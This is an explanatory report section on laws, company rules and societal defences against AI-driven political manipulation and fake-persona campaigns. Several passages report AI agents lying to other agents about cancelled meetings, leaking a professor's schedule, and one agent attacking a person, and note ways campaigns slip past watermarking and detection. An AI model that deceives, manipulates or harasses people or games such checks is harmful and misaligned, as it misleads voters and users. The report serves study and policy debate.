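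They also note that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that checking faces or fingerprints instead creates privacy risks. Dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity to speak safely. A hostile government could refuse to give them a credential, and even if a website never learns their names, the issuer may keep a list of everyone who has one.

Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour systems that let verified people post anonymously. Platforms could also make the credentials optional, so that nobody loses their account for not having one. But if most users had one, readers might start to treat everyone else as a bot, including people with good reasons to avoid an identity check.

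## What do laws and company rules require?

Finding a fake account stops a campaign only if somebody has the power or duty to act. The European Union has the most detailed rules on AI manipulation, but as of December 2026 none of them bans covert influence campaigns outright. The United States relies mainly on state laws, some of which courts have struck down. China requires labels on AI content as part of a wider system of state control over speech. AI companies also write rules for their own products and do most of the enforcement themselves.

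### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
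- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator must also show a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone intended the harm. The ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate people because human raters rewarded it during training. Lawful persuasion is allowed. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

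Significant harm is usually the hardest condition to meet in a political case. The Commission mainly means physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effect on each individual must still be significant.

Suppose an agency runs 1,000 AI personas in a French city. Some befriend pensioners and sell them worthless bonds. Others pose as neighbours and spread a false story that a candidate for mayor plans to close the hospital.

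| Condition | Selling worthless bonds | Spreading the hospital story |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an AI system | Met | Met |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Met | Met |
| Distorted decision | Met if the false friendship led to the purchase | Hard to show for any particular voter |
| Significant harm | Met if pensioners lose their savings | Probably not met, since a changed vote doesn't injure or impoverish the voter |

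The ban therefore covers the fraud much more clearly than the election campaign. A separate part of Article 5 protects people from systems that exploit their age, disability, or social or economic situation, which could also help the pensioners. That part doesn't cover loneliness, though exploiting it may still break the general ban.

The hospital story could fall under the ban if it did more than change votes, for instance if the personas incited people to attack the candidate. A regulator might also argue that the campaign harmed the city's voters as a group, because the Commission says that indirect and systemic effects matter too. But the Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, so this argument would probably fail. EPD's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticises the guidelines for their lack of concrete election examples. (EPD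 is the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy.)

A newer ban avoids the problem of having to prove that someone was harmed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban "nudifier" systems, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Regulators can act even against a company that never intended its product for this purpose, if the misuse was foreseeable and the safeguards were inadequate. A similar ban on political manipulation would be much harder to write, because it is harder to define when campaigning becomes manipulation than to define a nude image.

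### Systems built to influence elections

The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. Companies may sell them, but must first assess and reduce the risks. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system falls into this category only if it is designed to influence votes and voters are directly exposed to its output.

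An agent that replies to voters, such as a chatbot that argues for a candidate, would be high-risk whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group ran it. Tools that generate campaign material for staff would not be, so software that drafts 50 posts for an operator to publish, as in the Kenyan case, might escape the high-risk rules even if voters read the same words.

None of this applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for these systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

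### Disclosure and labels

Article 50 of the AI Act applies more directly to fake personas, because it doesn't require proof that they caused harm. It imposes duties on providers, who develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and on deployers, who use AI systems professionally.

| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
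| Add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The 2026 amendment set the later date for older systems and, according to the law firm Cooley, left the other dates in the table unchanged. All four duties now apply. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

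The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how these duties work. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says that AI agents are among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. William Fry, another law firm, lists bots on social networks among the Commission's examples. An agent that poses as a neighbour and chats with voters would therefore break the rule even if it never changed a vote. But AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says that the duty applies only to systems that communicate directly with a person, so it may not cover an account that posts articles and never replies.

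The labelling duty for text could cover such an account, but it has a large exception for text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just the spelling. The French agency's fake news sites published articles automatically, so they would probably have needed labels if the rule had applied in 2025. A propagandist who reads every article before publication might claim the exception, but approving claims they know to be false would hardly count as checking the facts.

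The duty to mark AI content has a gap for short posts. In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code, drawn up by independent experts, on how to mark and label AI content (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Companies that follow the code don't have to watermark text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), and most comments from fake accounts are shorter than that.

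Labels also don't stop people from lying. Article 50 would probably now require a label on the AI-made video in which Hungary's opposition leader seemed to announce pension cuts, but it wouldn't prevent a politician from sharing the video.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a separate voluntary code from July 2025, covers the models that companies use to build chatbots and agents. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

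The code addresses models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers that sign it promise to set limits on acceptable risk in advance, test their models against those limits and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This approach suits elections better than the Article 5 ban because it covers the danger to a whole population. But it regulates what developers do before and after releasing a model, not what an operator later does with it.

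Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the ban and the code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They recommend also testing how often a model tries to manipulate people, because developers can observe this before release more easily than they can predict serious harm.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that refuse must still follow the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

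### What large platforms must do

According to EUbusiness, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU to reduce risks to elections. At least once a year, they must assess whether their services could harm civic discourse or electoral processes, and how fake accounts and automated activity add to the danger. They must then take reasonable measures against these risks and pay for an independent audit.

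The DSA can address harm that is too small to notice in any one person, because it covers effects on society. To establish a breach, the Commission has to show that the platform's assessment or response was inadequate, not just that a campaign got through. It can then fine the platform up to 6% of its global turnover, according to Nordot.

Enforcement on elections has been slow. In December 2024, after Romania annulled an election, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks. A year later it had not reached a decision. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, a textbook chapter, uses the case as its opening example. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X. X had sold blue "verified" badges without properly checking who was behind the accounts, and the Commission also found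 faults in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to its data. These failings make fake accounts harder to spot, but the Commission didn't fine X for failing to stop an influence operation.

The 45-million threshold also leaves out some platforms. Telegram, where the MEK-linked network impersonated an activist, reported 41 million monthly users in the EU in early 2024.

### The United States

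No general US federal law requires people who run AI accounts to disclose that the accounts are AI. California's bot law, in force since 2019, bans using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in the state in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It covers only accounts whose activity is almost entirely automated, so an operator who personally writes or chooses many of the posts could argue that it doesn't apply.

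By the end of 2025, more than half of US states had laws on deepfakes in elections. Some require labels, while others ban deceptive deepfakes shortly before a vote. A Texas law passed in 2019, one of the first, makes it a crime to create a deceptive deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The advertisement with the invented James Talarico monologue still appeared in Texas, but whether it broke this law depends on details such as when it ran.

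These laws are vulnerable to legal challenge because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws. One required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes, and the judge found that it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The other restricted people from distributing such deepfakes, and he found it violated the First Amendment. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

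Older laws sometimes work better. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire $6 million under rules against falsifying caller ID. It didn't have to prove that the calls had kept anyone from voting. A jury later acquitted him of criminal charges, including voter suppression.

The US government has more legal freedom to act against foreign operators than against domestic ones, because the First Amendment doesn't protect foreigners who speak from abroad. But in 2025 it closed or cut back the main offices that did this work. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February, and the cybersecurity agency CISA put on leave staff who worked on election disinformation. The State Department closed its office on foreign information manipulation in April, and in August the Director of National Intelligence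 announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials argued that some of this work had led to censorship of Americans.

Some federal work on the problem continued after the closures. US officials described the Iranian and Chinese agent campaigns to The New York Times in 2026. But state election officials and platforms now have fewer offices to call when they find something suspicious.

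### China

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover more of the companies involved than the EU's do. AI services must add visible labels to much of the content they generate and put hidden labels in the files' metadata. Platforms must check for hidden labels and warn users about suspected AI content even when a file has none. Users can ask a service for content without a visible label, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

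In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, also published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality and forms emotional bonds with users. The draft banned emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions. It required services to tell users they were talking to an AI, to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to respond to signs of dependence. The draft comes closer than the EU's election rules to addressing the danger of an agent that spends months winning someone's trust.

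But the same draft banned content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, and the Chinese authorities decide what counts as a rumour. Chinese platforms must also know their users' real identities, which makes fake accounts harder to run but exposes dissidents. The rules mainly protect people inside China, and a company like GoLaxy could obey the rules at home while building propaganda systems for use abroad.

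### Three company approaches

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities would require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. Akbulut and colleagues later published more detail on that assessment's methods, so outsiders can repeat the experiments. But the threshold has no numerical cutoff, and Google decides what counts as "substantial" and "severe".

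OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original framework, from 2023, had included persuasion among the risks the company tracked before releasing a model, and in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk in this category. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It reserved the framework for risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

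This change is defensible because the harm a persuasive model does depends heavily on who uses it and how many people they reach. But OpenAI's investigators usually find an operation after it has started, while a threshold could delay a dangerous model before anyone used it. Despite the change, the EU code that OpenAI signed still requires it to assess harmful manipulation.

Anthropic's usage policy sets out what customers may do with Claude. In September 2025 the company replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with a narrower one on political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. A candidate can now get help with an honest speech, but the Malaysian platform's voter profiles and fake accounts would clearly break the policy. When Anthropic finds such an operation, it disrupts the activity and uses what it learns to improve its safeguards.

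### Which rules bind, and who can check

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | Providers and deployers, including foreign ones whose systems or output people use in the EU | National regulators and the AI Office |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | The AI Office, which receives their reports |
| DSA | The largest platforms | The Commission and auditors, and the public through published reports |
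| Google DeepMind's threshold | Google, by its own promise | Google, though outsiders can repeat some of the tests |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies | Their customers, by contract | The companies themselves |

A company can usually rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, as OpenAI did. Some laws now make these frameworks harder to ignore. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish one and follow it. But the law covers catastrophes such as biological attacks, and its definition of catastrophe doesn't include political manipulation.

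A usage policy binds customers more firmly, because the company can close their accounts. But an operator who loses access to Claude can move to another model, and outsiders can't tell how often a company overlooks a violation.

### Who slips through

The law often covers foreign operators but is hard to enforce against them. The EU's AI Act applies to a propaganda office in Tehran if people in the EU receive its output, but no European regulator can inspect the office or easily collect a fine from it. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a covert campaign by an EU country's own army.

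Open-weight models create a similar problem. Article 50 applies to AI systems and, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models. Someone who downloads a model and builds a network of personas with it probably becomes the provider of a new system, with a duty to disclose that the personas are AI. A covert operator will ignore this duty, and no AI company is in a position to notice. According to Conventus Law, a draft of the guidelines didn't treat platforms that only distribute AI content as deployers, so Article 50 wouldn't require them to add the missing labels.

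For-hire firms in the EU are easier to punish. The French agency had a registered business, and a regulator could now investigate it for failing to label its articles. Its clients are much harder to punish. Since October 2025, EU law has required paid political advertising to name its sponsor and has banned most non-EU sponsors in the three months before a vote. But a regulator can enforce these rules only if it can show that someone paid, and Anthropic couldn't identify any of the agency's clients.

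Domestic politicians are hard to regulate, even though they are easy to find. In the United States, the First Amendment protects much of what they say, even when it is false. In the EU, they may have to label deepfakes, but a national regulator might have to enforce that duty against the government that appointed its leaders. A broad ban on manipulation would also be dangerous, because a government could use it against its opponents.

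These rules are hardest to apply to harm that is spread thinly over many people. If a campaign made 500,000 people slightly less willing to trust an honest electoral commission, none of them would have suffered significant harm, so Article 5 probably wouldn't apply, even if the losing side later refused to accept the result. The DSA could require a large platform to reduce this risk, and the EU code could require a developer to consider it before releasing a model. But if the operator disclosed its use of AI and labelled its posts, a regulator would have few grounds to act against it under Article 5 or Article 50.

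## How can governance act on society as well as on the model?

A model can write the same 50 comments about electricity prices for a teacher preparing a class on propaganda and for the Kenyan operator who wanted such comments to pass as the views of ordinary citizens. The harm depends on who asked for the comments, where they appear and whether readers believe ordinary citizens wrote them, so nobody can measure it by testing the model alone. Some proposals therefore focus on society, including the money people make from fake activity, the evidence investigators share and the ability of voters and institutions to cope with manipulation.

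### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) sorts safety tests into three layers. Capability tests examine the AI system itself, for instance how often it states falsehoods. Human-interaction tests examine the people who use the system or see its output, and might measure how many of them believe the falsehoods. Systemic-impact tests look for effects across a society, such as falling trust in the news.

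A synthetic consensus needs all three. The tests below are illustrations for a local forum that is arguing about a new road.

| Layer | Question | Possible test | Who is best placed to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the system play many people who seem independent? | Ask it for comments from 100 invented residents, and measure how often it complies and how alike they sound | The model's developer |
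| Human interaction | Do readers believe the crowd and move towards it? | Show volunteers the forum with or without the invented residents, then ask for their own view and their guess at other people's | The company that builds a product on the model |
| Systemic impact | Does the crowd change what the town does? | Follow many forums over time, and compare artificial activity with changes in membership, rules and council decisions | Governments and independent researchers |

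The three results can differ. A model that imitates residents perfectly may do little harm on a forum whose members know each other, while a mediocre one could mislead members of a forum that ranks comments by likes.

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety tests that researchers had applied to generative AI by October 2023 and found that most measured capability. The persuasion experiments described earlier have since filled part of the gap in human-interaction tests. Systemic effects remain much harder to test, because there is no control group for a whole country. They may also be hard to predict from the behaviour of individual agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes risks that arise only when agents interact, such as trading agents that end up colluding in an energy market. Its cases are scenarios, but a mild version of the effect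 appeared in the naming-game experiment, where AI agents developed a shared preference.

Weidinger and colleagues all worked for a developer, Google DeepMind, but they recommend that the people who build a system should not be able to see or reconstruct the tests used to assure the public that it is safe. Once a company trains its models to do well on a test, a good score is weaker evidence of safety.

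### Removing the profit from fake activity

Fake accounts can make a platform money by inflating the engagement figures that drive its revenue. Users who don't notice the fakes can't easily punish the platform by leaving. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to pay nothing for content that swarms have spread, and to discount artificial engagement when they rank posts and share revenue. They also want platforms to publish audited figures for bot traffic, which advertisers could use to negotiate prices.

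An audit is easier than it sounds, because an auditor can estimate how many accounts are fake without knowing which ones. Take the earlier example of a detector that catches 95% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. If it flags 2.93% of all accounts on a platform, the auditor can calculate:

share of fake accounts = (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%

About two-thirds of the flagged accounts are genuine, but the estimated total of fake accounts is still right, and the auditor has not accused any individual user. The estimate depends on knowing the detector's error rates. If the detector actually flagged 2.5% of genuine accounts, the auditor would report 1.5% of accounts as fake when the true figure was 1%.

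Not all platforms will adopt these measures voluntarily, so regulators or large advertisers would have to insist on them. Their main weakness is that they work only on people who want money. They would hurt an agency that depends on search traffic but have little effect on a state propaganda office. Withholding revenue also requires judging individual accounts, so genuine creators would sometimes lose income by mistake.

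Schroeder and colleagues also want to disrupt the market for hired manipulation, where sellers offer everything from fake followers to whole campaigns. The low prices in the NATO centre's test suggest that existing measures have done little to make manipulation expensive. Prosecutors could pursue the sellers, and payment and advertising companies could refuse to serve them. Schroeder and colleagues say the rules must also cover parties, officeholders and their contractors. Such rules are hard to pass because the sellers' customers include politicians, who would have to vote for them.

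### Pooling the evidence

Investigators sometimes have to wait for evidence that only a company holds, as Malaysia's regulator did. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", which could shorten such delays. It would be a network of universities, charities and international bodies that agree on common standards of evidence. Journalists and whistleblowers could contribute, and vetted researchers could analyse platform data in a protected setting. An impartial international team would investigate serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to impose penalties.

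A shared case file might also have shown whether the Iranian network that Meta removed was the one The New York Times described. Building such a file would require platforms and AI companies to hand over data that they now release at their own discretion. Schroeder and colleagues want governments to encourage platforms to give independent researchers access to their data, with safeguards for users' privacy.

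The observatory is an untested idea, and its impartiality would be hard to protect. Governments that run influence operations sit in many international bodies and could block an investigation, and a government that funded the observatory could push it to investigate rivals. The observatory would also face the same accusations of censorship that US government offices faced, and it would have fewer defenders. Publishing the evidence behind each finding would help, because outsiders who distrusted the institution could still check its reasoning.

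### Rules for agents that deal with each other

Many agents will act openly for their owners, and they will increasingly have to deal with other people's agents. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle this in a routine task, arranging meetings between a professor and up to seven students or teaching assistants, each represented by an agent. The researchers ran each version ten times.

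Even honest agents often failed. In one version, the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and treated each conversation separately, so it couldn't combine the replies. It never booked a group meeting with three or more assistants. When it could see all its conversations, it succeeded in nine out of ten runs with seven assistants.

In one test, a dishonest agent told another that a competing appointment had been cancelled. This simple lie worked every time when both agents ran on GPT-5.4. It worked in two or three runs out of ten when one of them ran on Claude Opus 4.8, though the researchers had refined the attack on GPT-5.4. In another test, several agents each asked about a different weekday so that a stalker could work out a professor's whole week. The professor's agent revealed availability and named events on the calendar in every run. Each request looked harmless, and only someone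 who saw all the conversations could have recognised the plan.

Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", a set of software layers between an agent and the others it meets:

- Each agent signs its messages, so that recipients can verify which agent sent them and which known person or organisation it represents.
- The messaging system keeps group conversations in order.
- A filter checks each message against the owner's rules and the sender's authority.
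- Shared norms set out who may speak next, about what, and who may cancel a decision.
- Institutions inspect tamper-evident records and can withdraw an agent's access.

Signed identities could weaken a synthetic consensus among agents. If signatures show that 1,000 agents all represent one company, other agents can count them as one voice. But the researchers tested only some improvements to messaging, not the complete harness. A verified agent can also lie, as the false cancellations showed. A swarm that poses as human won't sign anything, so agent identifiers would need to be paired with a way to recognise people, such as a personhood credential.

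Identifiers would also make it practical to hold owners liable. A legislature could require owners to pay for harm their agents cause, even if they didn't order it, and a registry could keep an owner's name private unless a court asked for it. Scott Shambaugh would then have had someone to hold responsible as soon as the agent attacked him. An owner who plans to harass people would probably use a false name or stay unregistered, so the rule would work better against careless owners than malicious ones. It would also create a list of people who run agents, which a repressive government could abuse.

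### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they encounter it. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested it on 19,735 people, nearly all of them aged 45 or over. Some watched a short video about one of three tactics: scapegoating, removing context, or discrediting opponents with personal attacks. Others watched career highlights of the footballer Lionel Messi.

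The prebunking videos made people better at telling manipulative posts from ordinary ones and improved their stated choices about what to share. The effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations, which means that a random viewer of a prebunking video would do better than a random viewer of the football video roughly 52% to 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

The videos came from a campaign by Google and the non-profit Moonshot that reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. Google's surveys during the campaign found an average improvement of only about 1.5%. Some of the researchers work for the organisations that made the videos, and participants rated the posts immediately after watching. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), a study of 806 Instagram users that Google also funded, found that people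 who had seen the material were 21 percentage points better at identifying manipulation in a headline, and that the effect persisted for five months.

Prebunking may work much less well in a real feed. In five experiments in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, it reduced engagement with emotional posts only when the feed contained nothing but artificial posts relevant to the lesson. The effect seemed to disappear once the feed also included real tweets or posts that used other tricks. Learning to recognise manipulation in a quiz may also do little to stop people from sharing it. To estimate the effect on sharing, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) had to assume that a result from YouTube applied to Twitter, lasted a month and reduced sharing in proportion.

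Warnings may also teach people to distrust everything, as Hoes and colleagues found for some common measures. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* by teaching people 13 groups of persuasion strategies, drawn from 214,646 fact-checked claims, and reminding them that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. Among 749 Americans, belief in true claims stayed the same. The training didn't significantly improve people's overall ability to tell true claims from false, but for unfamiliar claims it widened the gap between their ratings of the two by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.80.

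The same lesson helped a language model considerably more. GPT-4o-mini rated claims about events after its training, and its average rating for true claims was 0.77 points higher than for false ones before the lesson and 2.06 points higher afterwards. Such a lesson might help chatbots assess obscure rumours that no reliable outlet has covered. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, needed the reminder, because learning the strategies alone made it worse at telling true claims from false ones.

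Facts about how elections work may be more useful than lessons about rhetoric. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of answering claims of fraud in the United States and Brazil. The first, prebunking, warned people that false claims were coming and explained how officials secure the vote. The second quoted credible people who rejected fraud claims even though doing so went against their own side's interest. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that prebunking did more to restore confidence in both countries. In a further experiment with 2,030 participants, prebunking worked better without any mention of conspiracies or insurrection. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, says in Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025) that the messages work because the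 facts are new to people.

Election officials could send such messages, but would probably need to repeat them. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) found that articles written with AI durably reduced belief in particular election rumours, but the gain in confidence in national elections disappeared within a week. Outside experts quoted in Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* also doubt how well the approach works in real life. Still, the approach seems unlikely to do much harm. Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation What Works* (2024), a review of nine kinds of intervention, found that corrections before or after exposure generally helped and didn't make people distrust true information.

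### Institutions that can survive a rumour

A local newspaper reporter can phone the hospital and report within an hour that it isn't closing, which gives residents an answer and chatbots something accurate to find. Charities, readers or governments would have to pay for the newsroom, and whoever pays may want to control it, as with Wagner's radio station in Bangui. An independent board that awards grants for several years at a time would make interference harder. It is plausible that local news would help, but none of these trials tested whether a funded newsroom protects a town from an AI campaign.

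Elections can be designed so that a rumour about the count is easy to check. If voters mark paper ballots, officials can draw some at random and compare them with the announced result. In one common method for a race between two candidates, the average number of ballots they need is roughly:

ballots ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m²

Here m is the winner's lead as a fraction of the votes, and α is the largest acceptable chance of missing a wrong result. With α at 10%, officials need to sample about 460 ballots for a lead of 10 percentage points and about 11,500 for a lead of 2 points. If the sample doesn't support the announced winner, officials count every ballot by hand.

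Losing candidates who benefit from doubt can still reject the audit, but their supporters can watch it. The audit can settle only disputes about counting, so no recount could have resolved the one over Romania's 2024 election. For disputes like that, legislatures need to decide before the vote what evidence would justify annulling it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on controlling the models. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that spending on preparing institutions for AI is only a tiny fraction of what companies and investors spend on making it more capable.

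This argument is particularly strong for manipulation, because a paper ballot or a good local reporter helps even when nobody can identify the operator. But a neglected defence isn't necessarily effective, and the prebunking trials suggest modest gains. Kapoor and colleagues wrote the essay to announce a research organisation that will study such questions, so much of the evidence is still to come. Resilience can also leave the public paying for risks that companies create. Ministers get little credit for preventing an election crisis, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

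Better measurement might help guide spending. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes assessing a society's vulnerability to AI, and its capacity to cope and adapt, alongside tests of the models. For election rumours, that could mean measuring how long a false claim usually circulates before a trusted source answers it.

### Agents that answer back

Schroeder and colleagues consider defensive AI agents that could respond to falsehoods spread by other AIs. These agents would post accurate information under a clear label, or warn a community that a campaign has targeted it. In experiments, chatbots have weakened belief in conspiracy theories among people who had agreed to a conversation, but those experiments didn't test an official bot that joins an argument uninvited.

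Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most perilous of their countermeasures, because a government could use the agents to drown out its critics. Suppose protesters all share the same slogan, and a ministry declares them a foreign swarm and sends 500 labelled agents to answer them. Readers can see from the labels who is speaking, but the protesters still can't make themselves heard. An honest ministry could also mistake protesters for a swarm, and if it relied on a detector as lopsided as the one in the Telegram test, it would send most of its corrections to one side.

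The proposal calls for independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign, and verification of the manipulation before any intervention. It also calls for few messages, since a flood of official bots would fill a platform with the artificial speech they are meant to counter. A government that wanted to suppress dissent could ignore these conditions, so countries without independent courts and regulators shouldn't build such agents.

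Schroeder and colleagues also suggest "AI shields", which would be safer because users could choose whether to turn them on. The shields would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. The software could score posts on the user's own device to protect privacy. But if the shields learned from users' reports, a swarm could report its opponents' posts and approve its own.

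### Who decides what counts as manipulation?

Leaving the problem to platforms risks market failure, because fake engagement can be profitable and users can't detect it. Schroeder and colleagues give equal weight to government failure. Officials could punish only the platforms they dislike, or write rules that shut out new designs, such as networks with no central owner. Schroeder and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules through commerce, so a platform that refused an audit would lose its advertisers or its place in app stores. This keeps officials out of decisions about individual posts, but it lets a few large companies cripple a platform, and a government could privately pressure those companies.

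The risk of government failure depends on what the government demands. Requiring platforms to publish audited totals or give researchers access doesn't restrict anyone's speech, so even a biased official could do only limited damage with such a law. That official would have far more power under a law that lets officials remove accounts or send AI agents into an argument. Governments therefore have a good case for compelling platforms to publish information, and a much weaker case for deciding which campaigns people may see.

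Like Meta, Schroeder and colleagues would judge accounts by how they behave rather than by whether their posts are true. This avoids some political arguments, but someone still has to set the threshold, and a stricter one catches more swarms but also silences more genuine activists. Weidinger and colleagues argue that such choices are always value judgements, and that their legitimacy has to come from suitable institutions or from fair processes that include the people affected.

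Dividing the work among several institutions is one way to limit abuse. A legislature could define the offence, independent researchers could test the detectors on different political groups, and a court could hear appeals from people who lost their accounts. Schroeder and colleagues would also require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated activity, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. These steps all take time, so a false story released the night before a vote can influence voters before any court hears the case.
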